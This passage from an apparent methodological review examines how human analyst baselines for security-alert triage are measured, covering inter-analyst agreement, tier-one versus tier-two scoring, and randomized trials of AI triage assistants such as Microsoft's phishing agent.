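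On both the anomaly set and the learned set, kappa was as high as the escalation rates allowed, which can happen only if one analyst escalated everything the other did and more. On the anomaly set, the figures fit exactly if Analyst 3 escalated all 50 alerts that Analyst 2 did and 60 others. The verdicts are consistent with the analysts ranking the alerts in the same order and differing only in how readily they escalated. The usual label for these kappas, "moderate", could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the analysts often saw the alerts differently.

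An agent could also have a low kappa with an analyst because the two escalate at different rates, even if they rank alerts the same way. If it ranked alerts exactly as Analyst 2 did but escalated as often as Analyst 1, its kappa with Analyst 2 could not exceed 0.22. A SOC could fix that by changing the agent's threshold, but this would not be enough to fix an agent that ranked the wrong alerts highest. Testers can distinguish the two problems by reporting escalation rates alongside kappa, or by asking analysts and agents to score how suspicious each alert is.

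### Was the comparison set hard to judge?

Differences in threshold explain only part of the result on the comparison set. If the three analysts had ranked the alerts identically, their kappas would have been 0.22, 0.32 and 0.79, for an average of 0.45. The actual average was just below zero, so they must also have ranked the alerts differently.

This doesn't show that the alerts were hard. If they had contained too little evidence for a verdict, all three analysts should have done little better than guessing, but Analyst 1 matched the SOC's earlier verdict on 87% of them. Analyst 4 did about as well as someone escalating at random, and Analyst 2 did far worse. Calculated from the published rates, Analyst 2 escalated about 29% of the harmless alerts but only 5% of the malicious ones. Guessing would not produce such a strong pattern in the wrong direction. Analyst 2 may have followed a rule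 opposite to the one behind the SOC's earlier verdicts, or the answers may have been recorded incorrectly.

The analysts probably used a simple rule because they had so little time. A 45-minute session allows 1.4 seconds per alert for a set of 2,000 and 0.9 seconds for a set of 3,027, whereas Moosmann and colleagues allowed about five minutes per case. Nobody can open a log or look up a server that quickly, so the analysts must have sorted the list and marked many alerts at once. Many of the alerts also looked alike. All 74,909 formed only 503 distinct patterns on the seven features that the researchers used to group them, and the learned set came from just 32 patterns. If analysts handled similar alerts in blocks, the 3,027 verdicts on that set could represent as few as 32 separate judgments. The study would then contain far fewer separate judgments than its 13,798 decisions, and one hasty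 choice about a common pattern could change kappa a great deal.

Another weakness of the comparison between sets is that no pair of analysts judged both a set chosen by a model and the comparison set. Analyst 3 was in both of the pairs with higher agreement but never saw the comparison set. The difference in agreement may therefore be due to the analysts as much as to the alerts. The comparison set was also not an ordinary unranked queue, because the researchers had removed the alerts that the models ranked highest.

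Precision and recall are also less certain than they look, because the reference verdicts came from the same SOC as the four analysts. One field, the detection system's classification of the alert, predicted those verdicts almost perfectly, ranking a malicious alert above a harmless one 99.5% of the time. If the analysts' lists showed that field, an analyst could have reproduced the SOC's earlier verdicts by sorting on it. That would explain how Analyst 3 matched all 3,027 verdicts on the learned set within 45 minutes. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether past verdicts have influenced the classification.

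Some of the study's figures are also difficult to reconcile. The models' reported results imply that the three sets of alerts they selected contained almost no harmless ones, but only 38% to 43% of the alerts in those sets were malicious according to the reference verdicts. A statistical model that used the detection system's classification and six other features ranked alerts correctly only 80% of the time, although the classification alone supposedly did so 99.5% of the time. Until the researchers explain these discrepancies, the precision and recall figures can't support firm conclusions about the analysts' skill.

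The escalation rates do not depend on the reference verdicts. Three analysts from one SOC received the same 2,000 alerts, and one escalated more than three and a half times as many as another. It is unclear how far this reflects their normal work, because they had so little time. A better test would give the same analysts a few dozen distinct alerts of each kind and enough time to investigate them.

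### Alerts that mislead most people

In the pairs that Kersten and colleagues tested, the two analysts were never both wrong about the same alert. Studies with less experienced people show that mistakes can cluster on particular alerts. The same researchers gave three of their alerts to cybersecurity master's students, the kind of people the SOC recruits as junior analysts. The students had a 90-minute lesson and a practice alert, and some used the new investigation tool. Of the 54 whose answers the researchers analyzed, 81.5% gave the right verdict on a failed network scan, 75.9% on a real infection, and 48.1% on the third alert.

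That alert concerned web requests that appeared to be for files outside the permitted folders. The outside machine had connected successfully many times, which looked alarming, but it had not transferred any malicious file. The students split 28 to 26 in favor of escalating the alert, so two students chosen at random would agree about half the time. Both of the working analysts who judged it closed it, which was correct. Over all three alerts, the students' average agreement was 60% and their kappa was 0.21, well below the analysts' figures on the full set of 20.

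In an older experiment, people agreed on the wrong answer. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, asked 51 participants to follow a written guide and judge 50 simulated impossible travel alerts each. These alerts fire when someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. The cause can be a stolen password or a phone that connects through its home country. False alarms made up half of one group's alerts and 86% of the other's.

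In both groups, about 75% of participants gave the right verdict on the average alert. If all the alerts had been equally difficult and mistakes independent, two participants would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The published averages and spread imply that they agreed about 71% of the time. Agreement was higher because many participants misjudged some alerts and none misjudged others. Only 16% were right about the hardest alert, but two participants would have agreed on it more than 70% of the time, nearly always on the wrong verdict.

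Roden and Layman suggest why some of the alerts were difficult. Four involved mobile phones, and participants may have missed or forgotten a line near the end of the guide that explained how phones connect from abroad. Two others involved trips within Europe that were almost too fast to be possible. The researchers had labeled these two as false alarms, but participants probably escalated them to be safe. A SOC could reduce mistakes on the phone alerts by rewriting its guide. Escalating the European trips is defensible, so a tester would need to decide whether to change the reference verdicts.

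## Junior analysts scored against a senior analyst's verdicts

Determining which analysts are right requires a reference verdict, which comparing them with one another doesn't provide. The obvious source is a tier-two analyst, who receives the alerts that tier one escalates. The 2023 experiment by Kersten and colleagues, which supplied the earlier example of precision and recall, used this method. A second group of analysts in the experiment followed the structured thirteen-step process, and the difference between the groups shows how much a tier-one baseline can change.

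### One job, two levels of performance

The commercial SOC in Eindhoven hired the ten analysts as interns in two batches of five. All ten received the SOC's ordinary training. The first batch also received in-depth training in the structured process from a tier-two analyst and filled in a worksheet for each step as they worked.

The researchers assembled 178 alerts from a customer's network and 22 from ten malware attacks that they replayed into the monitoring system. They divided the 200 alerts into ten sets of 20, with one attack in each set. Every analyst reviewed four sets, or 80 alerts, and judged whether each alert was worth escalating.

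One tier-two analyst labeled 50 of the 200 alerts blind to provide the reference verdicts. The 50 were all 22 attack alerts and 28 others chosen at random. Labeling all 200 would have taken the analyst away from regular work for too long, so only 20 of each junior analyst's 80 verdicts were scored.

| | Ordinary training | Structured process |
|---|---|---|
| All scored verdicts | 82 of 100 (82%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
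| Alerts worth escalating | 29 of 44 (65.9%) | 39 of 44 (88.6%) |
| Other alerts | 53 of 56 (94.6%) | 53 of 56 (94.6%) |
| Individual accuracy | 70% to 90% | 90% to 95% |

The whole difference comes from the alerts that deserved escalation, where the groups were almost 23 points apart. An agent that recognized 80% of these alerts would score well above one group of tier-one analysts and well below the other, although both groups had the same job at the same SOC and similar backgrounds. "Tier-one level" therefore varies from group to group, and a vendor that uses the phrase should say how the analysts were trained.

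The analysts' notes suggest why the scores differed. Those without the process typically dismissed an alert after a single check. One closed a botnet alert because the connection contained only ten packets, below a minimum of 50. The SOC had no such minimum for botnets, and the figure seems to have come from its handling of password-guessing attacks. Two others closed an alert about possible malware because alerts of that type had usually been false. An analyst who followed the process also said such alerts never mattered, but escalated this one after collecting more evidence.

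### Training or hiring?

Kersten and colleagues assigned the groups by hiring date, not at random, because they wanted to check the process on the first batch before taking up more of the analysts' time. The second batch may simply have been weaker. Each analyst in one batch had a counterpart in the other who judged the same four sets, so the batches can also be compared pair by pair.

| Pair | Worth escalating: recognized with process | Worth escalating: recognized without | All 20: right with process | All 20: right without |
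|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 19 | 17 |
| 5 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18 | 18 |

In two pairs, the analyst without the process recognized as many of the alerts worth escalating as the analyst with it. The other three pairs account for the entire gap. The process may have helped analysts who would otherwise have done badly, or the group without it may have included three weaker analysts by chance.

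The published analysis found that the process raised the odds of a correct verdict by 167%, with a p-value of 0.035. That calculation treats every verdict as a separate observation. Kersten and colleagues did test for differences between individual analysts and found none that were significant, but 20 scored verdicts per person are too few to rule out sizable ones. Comparing the five pairs gives a weaker result. If the process made no difference and chance decided who did better in each pair, a total gap of at least ten verdicts in either direction would occur one time in eight. (Five pairs are so few that no result could have met the usual 5% standard.)

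Another possible explanation is that filling in a worksheet made the first batch work more slowly and carefully. The study did not measure how long either group took.

The gap between the batches may have come from the process or from a difference in ability, so a human baseline depends either on how the analysts were trained or on whom the SOC hired that season. Either way, five analysts from one intake are a poor sample of tier-one analysts in general.

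### What the scores leave out

Scoring only 50 alerts probably made both groups look more precise than they were. In the reference verdicts, the tier-two analyst marked 22 alerts as worth escalating, the same number that the replayed attacks had produced. This suggests that the analyst recognized every attack alert and found nothing worth escalating among the 28 ordinary ones. If none of the 150 unlabeled alerts was worth escalating either, each group's false alarms can be calculated from the number of times it escalated an alert.

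| | Ordinary training | Structured process |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations across all 200 alerts | 47 | 67 |
| Correct escalations | 29 | 39 |
| False alarms | 18 | 28 |
| Precision on all 200 alerts | 62% | 58% |
| Precision on the 50 scored alerts | 91% | 93% |

Precision falls because attack alerts made up 44% of the 50 scored alerts but only 11% of the full set of 200. The group with the process may also have raised more false alarms, although a difference of ten could be chance. If a tester compared an agent's precision on all 200 alerts with these analysts' precision on the 50, the agent would look much worse.

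The group that missed a third of the attack alerts agreed with each other about as often as the group that missed a ninth, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the difference in accuracy. Across all 200 alerts, kappa was 0.52 for pairs of analysts with the process and 0.45 for pairs without it, which is not a significant difference. At the groups' escalation rates, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 87% and 89% of alerts.

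All the replayed attacks involved malware, and the SOC monitored only network traffic. The same analysts might do better or worse on attacks that use stolen passwords or on alerts from individual computers.

### A later group at the same SOC

The study of four analysts and a new investigation tool, discussed in the previous section, provides a partial check on whether the earlier groups were typical. Kersten and colleagues ran it in November 2023 with a later intake, all trained in the structured process, and took the 20 alerts from the same pool of 50 labeled ones. The analysts gave 36 correct verdicts out of 40: 17 of 20 on alerts worth escalating (85%) and 19 of 20 on the rest (95%). The earlier group that used the process had similar scores, so it was probably not unusually strong. The later study doesn't show whether the group without the process was unusually weak, because all its analysts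 had the training.

Investigations took between 3 and 44 minutes, with a median of 16.5 minutes for alerts worth escalating and 7 for the others. Average speed therefore depends on the share of alerts worth escalating, so analysts tested on a set that is half attacks will appear slower than they would on a live queue. Thinking aloud probably also slowed the analysts.

Kersten and colleagues attribute three of the four mistakes to differences between the experiment and normal work, which is a little generous. For example, they blame one mistake partly on the tool's default search, which covered only the 30 minutes before and after the alert, but all four analysts had changed the time settings on other alerts. Excusing the three mistakes would raise the analysts' baseline score from 90% to 97.5%. A tester who excuses people's mistakes for such reasons should review the agent's mistakes in the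 same way, because an agent can also be misled by a replayed alert whose attack server has since shut down.

### Answers fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid depending on a senior analyst's opinion by testing people on an attack whose details the researchers already know. Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2017) did this with analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory in *Studying analysts' data triage operations in cyber defense situational analysis*. They used a simulated attack that the organizers of a 2012 data-analysis contest had published with a description of what happened. The attack lasted 40 hours on a network of about 5,000 machines, and the researchers selected a ten-minute window containing 239 intrusion alerts and 115,524 firewall records.

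Participants had up to an hour to find three kinds of malicious activity by infected workstations: contact with an attacker's servers over a chat protocol, failed attempts to send files out by one method, and successful attempts by another. Software recorded every search and selection, and participants could type in their hypotheses. Afterward, they wrote an account of the attack.

The researchers wanted to know how analysts reason, although this would be a good setting for a human baseline. They describe three strategies: narrowing the data step by step, following one clue from the alerts into the firewall records, and predicting the attacker's next move from the previous one. One participant who found the blocked file transfers guessed that the attacker would try another route, searched for it and found three successful connections.

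Two related papers, *Automate Cybersecurity Data Triage by Leveraging Human Analysts' Cognitive Process* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning From Experts' Experience* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2019), report error rates for automated triage rules built from the recordings, not for the analysts themselves.

It is also unclear how many participants were professionals. The 2017 account gives the number as 30. An earlier paper, *An integrated computer-aided cognitive task analysis method for tracing cyber-attack analysis processes* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2015), describes thirteen full-time analysts and seventeen doctoral students, also 30 in total. If both papers describe the same people, an average score for the group would reflect more students than professionals.

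For another experiment at the laboratory, described in *Results and Lessons Learned from a User Study of Display Effectiveness*, Garneau, Erbacher and colleagues had an experienced analyst invent the alert data, then asked 24 others to find the intrusion attempts. The participants performed well with an ordinary table and were about as accurate with a network diagram. Whoever invents such data knows which alerts are attacks, so the reference can't be wrong in the usual way. But invented attacks may be easier to recognize than real ones, or may differ from them in other ways.

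### When a senior analyst is a fair reference

Whether one senior analyst's verdict is good enough depends first on what the verdict means. At the Eindhoven SOC, an alert is worth escalating if at least one phase of an attack succeeded. Other SOCs use different criteria, and some escalate breaches of company policy that others ignore. A tier-two analyst has authority on what to escalate because tier two handles whatever tier one passes on. A high score then means that a junior analyst or an agent escalates what this SOC wants escalated. The SOC can use that result, but it may not hold for the next customer.

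Such a score can make analysts look unskilled when they don't know the SOC's rules, as the students in the later Eindhoven study show. Thirteen of them wrongly dismissed a real infection, but six of the thirteen had reported a key piece of evidence, the attacker's successful connection to the victim. Kersten and colleagues suggest that the students may not have understood what the SOC considered worth escalating. An agent that hasn't been given a SOC's escalation rules could lose points for the same reason.

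A senior analyst's verdict on whether an attack took place is only evidence and needs an independent check. The 2023 experiment would be hard to interpret without one, because a tier-two analyst helped devise the structured process and apparently also supplied the reference verdicts. Analysts trained in the process might agree with that analyst more often without getting any better at recognizing attacks. The replayed attacks largely rule out that explanation, because the group with the process did better only on alerts from known attacks. The two groups scored the same on ordinary alerts, where the reference was just one person's opinion. In a study that used only ordinary alerts, a rise from 82% to 92% could simply have meant that the analysts agreed more with the senior analyst.

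Seniority also doesn't help when the senior analyst relies on the same incomplete records as the junior analysts. For fair scoring, the senior analyst needs more evidence than they had, such as information from the machine's owner or from later events, and should work without seeing their verdicts.

A second senior analyst's verdicts would also help, because experts differ. The Eindhoven process went through four rounds of feedback before three senior staff had no further objections. At the ten minutes per alert the researchers allowed, one person could relabel the 50 reference alerts in a little over eight hours. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), by comparison, took its reference verdicts from expert graders and security researchers.

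A single senior analyst's verdicts can't show that an agent has reached tier-two level, because the person who provides the reference scores 100% by definition. Tier-two analysts need to be scored against something other than their own opinion, which the replayed attacks allow to a limited extent. If the tier-two analyst recognized all 22 attack alerts, as the matching numbers suggest, the 95% confidence interval for that person's recall is about 85% to 100%. The junior analysts who used the process had a recall of 88.6%, which is within that interval, so the data can't establish how far apart the two tiers are.

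## Unaided analysts in trials of AI assistance

Trials of AI tools provide more human scores than the small experiments at single SOCs. In a randomized trial, researchers assign analysts at random to work with or without an AI tool, then compare the groups. The unaided control group also serves as a human baseline.

Researchers design these trials to measure what the tool adds, and a trial can do that well but still give a poor baseline. If both groups have to use an unfamiliar program that lowers everyone's accuracy by ten points, the difference between the groups is still right, but the control group's score is ten points too low. An agent compared with that score will look ten points better than it should.

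### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most detailed baseline of this kind comes from Microsoft's trial of its Phishing Triage Agent, published in November 2025. The agent judges emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft's researchers recruited 167 analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 emails from a collection of 93 real reports, 11 of which were malicious. The 52 analysts in the control group worked alone, while 56 others saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation. A third group of 59 also saw no verdicts, apparently to separate the effect of the agent's queue sorting from that of its advice.

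The control group had a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.53, and took about 57 seconds per email. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If either is low, F1 is low too. Five of each analyst's 25 emails were malicious, so someone who called all of them malicious would have had a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. (The formula gives 0.55 for the control group's published precision and recall. The researchers may have averaged the analysts' individual F1 scores.)

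Microsoft reports that assisted analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The first figure is based on the assumption that the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest. The second figure is consistent with the same assumption. Because the agent classified the whole collection correctly, analysts would read only malicious emails, and the assisted analysts confirmed 88% of those. That gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.94, which is 77% higher than the unaided analysts' 0.53.

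Much of the gain per minute therefore comes from emails that analysts never open. The gain also depends on the base rate, because unaided analysts must read through the harmless emails to find the malicious ones. If malicious emails were twice as common, the advantage would shrink by about half. Microsoft has since advertised, without mentioning time, that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. That can't be true of these emails, since the unaided analysts found 79% of the malicious ones.

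### How the task and the pay shaped the baseline

Participants judged each email from a read-only folder of files and knew nothing about the company that had received it. An invoice from an odd-looking address may be routine for a firm that deals with the supplier every month, and an analyst in that firm's SOC could check this. The participants had to guess, which probably contributed to their many false alarms. Of the emails that the agent correctly cleared, the control group called 35% malicious. Of the 52 participants, 16 reported working in the field for less than a year and 19 for more than three.

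The scoring also encouraged false alarms. A correct verdict earned four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless email. If an analyst thought an email had a 30% chance of being malicious, calling it malicious would earn 1.2 points on average (30% of 4), and calling it harmless would earn 0.7. The two choices were worth the same at 20%, so an analyst who wanted points should have flagged every email above that level, even if it was probably harmless.

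This rule raises recall and lowers precision. The Eindhoven interns with ordinary training had the opposite profile, although attacks were also far more common in their test. The results don't show which group was better at recognizing attacks, because the groups had different reasons to escalate.

Giving more weight to missed attacks is reasonable, and many SOCs would give them more than four times the weight. But F1 doesn't use the weights that determined participants' pay. At the published rates, an average unaided analyst would have earned about 29 of a possible 40 points, and an analyst working through the agent's queue about 38. The assisted result is roughly 30% better on points, compared with 77% on F1.

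An analyst could also earn 20 points without reading anything, by quickly calling all 25 emails malicious or all 25 harmless. Speed counted as much as accuracy. The researchers ranked participants on both, multiplied the two percentiles, and paid $85 to the top tenth and $35 to those below the top 30% who had made a good-faith effort. Someone faster than 90% of participants and more accurate than 40% would therefore outrank someone who beat 59% on both. Because the 57 seconds per email comes from people competing on speed, a SOC that rewards careful work might see slower and more accurate verdicts.

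The researchers removed 13 participants with low scores. This probably excluded people who clicked through without trying, but it also raised the baseline if some of the 13 were weak analysts doing their best.

### The agent's perfect score

A perfect score on 11 malicious emails is weak evidence that an agent misses nothing. If its true recall were 76%, it would catch all 11 about one time in twenty, so 76% is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Microsoft measured a recall of about 80% on larger samples, and an agent with that recall would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

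The difference matters because, under the recommended workflow, malicious emails that the agent misses are closed without an analyst reading them. Of 100 malicious emails, an agent with 80% recall would pass 80 to the analysts, who would confirm 88% of them, or about 70. The unaided analysts would have found 79. Assistance would then lower recall but still raise F1 to about 0.83, if the agent continued to raise no false alarms.

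A SOC could still prefer AI assistance, because many organizations lack the staff to read every reported email and the unaided analysts' 79% applies only to emails that somebody opens. But the comparison no longer shows that assisted analysts catch more attacks when both groups work through the whole queue.

The baseline from these 52 analysts also covers only phishing. Microsoft has extended the same agent to some identity and cloud alerts, and the baseline can't be used to judge its performance on those.

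### Verdicts from analysts who have seen the agent's advice

The agent made no mistakes on the trial's emails, so the researchers showed the assisted group some false verdicts to see how analysts would respond. The table compares their answers with those of the control group, which judged emails of the same kinds without advice.

| Email | Advice shown to the assisted group | Result measured | Assisted | Unaided | p-value |
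|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | Called malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | Called harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | Called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Not malicious (false) | Called harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Advice that an email was malicious made little difference, and both of the gaps measured could be due to chance. Advice that an email was harmless had a large effect whether or not it was correct. When that advice was false, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group.

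Microsoft's researchers say that analysts do not accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them, which fits the table. They also acknowledge that analysts are less diligent about emails the agent has cleared, and argue that a SOC therefore gains little by having people review them. The size of the gain depends on how often the agent is wrong. Assisted analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, whereas automatic closure would catch none. If an agent missed 20 of every 100 malicious emails, review would catch about 11 of those 20.

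The effect also makes assisted analysts a poor source of reference verdicts. Suppose that a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 100 are malicious. Its agent catches 80 of these, misses 20 and raises no false alarms. At the rates in the table, the results would be:

| | Unaided analysts | Assisted analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the agent on all 1,000 emails | 65% | 85% |
| The agent's 20 misses that analysts identify | 17 | 11 |

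Most of the rise in agreement is legitimate, because advice helped the analysts clear harmless emails. But a tester who relied on the assisted verdicts would also count nine of the agent's 20 misses as correct, and those are the cases where an independent opinion is most useful.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured the same problem in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They asked 410 online workers to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the majority verdicts of people who had seen no suggestions. The same labels reached 0.79 when scored against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Suggestions can also make people agree more with each other. The share of the model's labels that all five reviewers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to as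 much as 38% with them. High agreement among assisted analysts could therefore come from a shared source of advice.

The labels were subjective and the workers were not experts, so professionals may be harder to sway. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no evidence of over-reliance in studies that gave experts their own kind of work. It suggests that many participants in other studies had no incentive to check the advice. Microsoft's participants were analysts doing a familiar kind of task, and false reassurance still raised their miss rate by 29 percentage points. But they were under time pressure and had no stake in the company's security, so the effect could be smaller in a working SOC.

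The effort of disagreeing with the AI may also matter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they rejected. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. In a SOC, one click is often enough to confirm a verdict that an alert is harmless, while overturning it means starting an investigation.

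In 2026, the security company Stellar Cyber announced trials in which its triage product processed 138,475 alerts, and its technology chief said that the AI and the analyst "almost always agree". According to the product's documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*, the system classifies alerts before analysts review them and confirm or override its verdicts. If the trials worked the same way, the agreement could reflect accurate verdicts, analysts' deference to them, or both.

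A tester can avoid the problem by recording each analyst's verdict before showing the agent's, then recording the analyst's verdict again. The first verdict is an unaided baseline, and the change between the two shows the effect of the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that asking people to decide first also reduces over-reliance. Hiding the agent's verdict may not be enough if the agent has also chosen which evidence the analyst sees. In a long field trial by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysts asked GPT-4 for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of their requests. They preferred evidence and context, which can also influence a verdict.

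### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that promotes security practices, tested longer investigations than Microsoft did. In July and August 2025, it randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to work with or without a tool from Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents to SOCs. Each participant investigated two escalated alerts, one about access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service and the other about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts. The unaided group used ordinary security tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

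The Alliance reports that the assisted group was 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second. Those percentages don't say how accurate the unaided analysts were. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives absolute figures:

| Alert | Unaided | Assisted | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
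| File storage | 86% | 97% | 13% |
| Failed logins | 81% | 85% | 5% |

These figures can't measure the same thing as the headline percentages, because a 22% improvement on 86% would be 105% and a 29% improvement on 81% would be 104%. Dropzone AI's download page, *Beyond the Hype*, refers to accuracy in identifying the required actions, while a company blog post says that assisted analysts were 22% to 29% more likely to reach the correct conclusion. It may be that the absolute figures cover conclusions and the headline percentages cover actions. Until the definitions are clear, a developer can't tell which human score to compare its agent with.

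If the absolute figures are the share of participants who reached the right conclusion, the result for the second alert is also weak. With about 74 people in each group, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 11-point gap on the first alert would be less likely to arise by chance.

Experts wrote ideal responses to each alert, and a seven-point rubric measured how many key investigative steps a participant completed. The rubric captures more of an investigation than a verdict does, but it again relies on experts' views of good work. Both alerts also seem to have described real attacks, since the study focused on cases where a person has to validate a malicious finding. If so, the accuracy scores don't measure how often unaided analysts raise false alarms.

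Completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the unaided group and by 16% in the assisted group. The Alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue. But the second alert was of a different kind, and the ordinary tools may have suited it less well. Giving half the participants the alerts in reverse order would help separate fatigue from difficulty.

The Alliance says its own analysts interpreted the data, and describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content of its research. Dropzone calls the study independent but also says it partnered with the Alliance. Vendor support gives readers more reason to want the full scoring rules, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

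### An earlier trial and the studies of 2026

An earlier Microsoft trial shows that a control group's score may have little to do with its members' expertise. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 novices and 147 security professionals on an AI assistant that helps investigate incidents. Participants answered multiple-choice questions worth 15 points and wrote an incident summary, which a language model checked for 15 key facts.

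| Group | Questions: unaided | Questions: assisted | Key facts: unaided | Key facts: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 | 5.89 | 10.61 |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

The choice of baseline greatly changes the result. The assistant improved the novices' scores on the questions by 35% and the professionals' by 7%. Assisted novices also scored higher than unaided professionals, but this is doubtful evidence that the tool turns beginners into experts, because the professionals included fewer key facts in their summaries than the novices did, with or without assistance. The professionals probably understood the incident at least as well, and may have written shorter summaries or put less effort into a task with no consequences.

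The professionals also had none of their usual tools, and many of the unaided novices seem to have given up and guessed. Edelman and colleagues excluded people who scored below chance. They also estimated how long unaided participants would have needed to match the assisted group's accuracy, because they did not consider the control group's raw times a fair measure of speed. The reported time savings, 26% for novices and 23% for professionals, therefore compare the assisted group's actual times with statistical estimates of unaided times.

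Studies from 2026 seem to have added little to these baselines. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset offered evidence from production or field use. It classed Microsoft's 2024 trial as vendor evidence, separate from peer-reviewed trials with analysts.

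*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with twelve analysts and twelve graduate students. Each judged 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations and saw four kinds of explanation. Accuracy ranged from 65% when the tool displayed only its confidence to 82% when it also gave reasons. Nobody worked without recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether even the best kind of explanation improved on unaided judgment. The 17-point difference among the same participants shows that "AI-assisted analyst" is no more a fixed standard than "tier-one analyst".

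Field studies are more realistic but often lack a fair comparison group. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers working inside a SOC built an AI companion that gathers evidence and drafts reports, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. The analysts decided whether to use it, and may have skipped it on alerts they already understood or turned to it only when they were busy. If so, comparing alerts handled with and without the companion would not separate its effect from differences in the alerts or the analysts' workload. Randomly assigning alerts to assisted or unaided work would solve that problem and give the SOC a baseline from its own staff, tools and queue.

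## Interviews and observation on why analysts reach different verdicts

Test scores show that analysts disagree, and interviews and observation can explain why. These methods don't show how often each cause applies, because interviewees describe the cases they remember and nobody counts the alerts that a colleague would have judged differently. Analysts' explanations can also be wrong. After the 30-minute test at a European SOC, analysts often told Moosmann and colleagues that information had been missing, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database.

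Qualitative studies point to four main causes: unwritten knowledge of the organization, different evidence, different thresholds for escalation, and different meanings of "false positive".

### Unwritten knowledge of the organization

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, then interviewed 21 for about an hour each. Five of the seven SOCs in the interviews monitored outside customers. Interviewees said that judging an alert depends on knowing the customer's business as well as its network. In one case, analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. An analyst who knew about the purchase could have closed the alert at once, while a colleague who had the same logs but didn't know could reasonably have escalated it.

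Sometimes nobody in the SOC has the fact an analyst needs. One team noticed a flood of ICMP traffic, which network devices use for tests and error messages. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. The networking team, which sat next to the analysts, didn't know about it either. In SOCs with government customers, secrecy rules can also prevent an analyst from ever seeing a network diagram.

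In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (2026), Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe a university SOC where two researchers worked as entry-level analysts. The student analysts there decided whether to close or escalate alerts partly by rules of thumb and undocumented knowledge. The researchers had to rely on an analyst's know-how themselves when basic decoders could not read the traffic behind one alert. Their account is based only on their own experience, so it doesn't show how common this reliance is.

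AI systems can lack the same knowledge. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations, all of whom had used language models. A SOC manager said a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone, including a new analyst, who doesn't know the backup schedule.

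### Different evidence

The 2025 field study by Kersten and colleagues is the most detailed record of what tier-one analysts look at. Five analysts at the Eindhoven SOC thought aloud during 400 investigations, and the researchers coded each piece of information the analysts mentioned. About a year later, four other analysts did 36 investigations using a tool that showed four kinds of information in separate tabs and offered ready-made searches. The table shows the share of investigations in which analysts obtained each kind.

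| Information | No tool: worth escalating | No tool: other alerts | With tool: worth escalating | With tool: other alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the alert | 80% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier or related alerts | 50% | 48% | 100% | 75% |
| Context, such as logs | 98% | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence of an attack | 89% | 54% | 100% | 69% |

Without the tool, analysts nearly always looked at context but often skipped the rest. They often said an alert was common, but only one analyst searched for how often it had fired before. In 24 investigations of alerts not worth escalating, they cited a "404" response, which means the requested page didn't exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert.

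The analysts also worked in different orders. The SOC's structured process follows the order of the rows in the table, and two of the five analysts kept to it more often than the others. Another often returned to the logs, and in one investigation switched eight times between finding a log and checking an outside address. All five had similar degrees, about three months' experience at the SOC and the same training, so background doesn't easily explain these differences.

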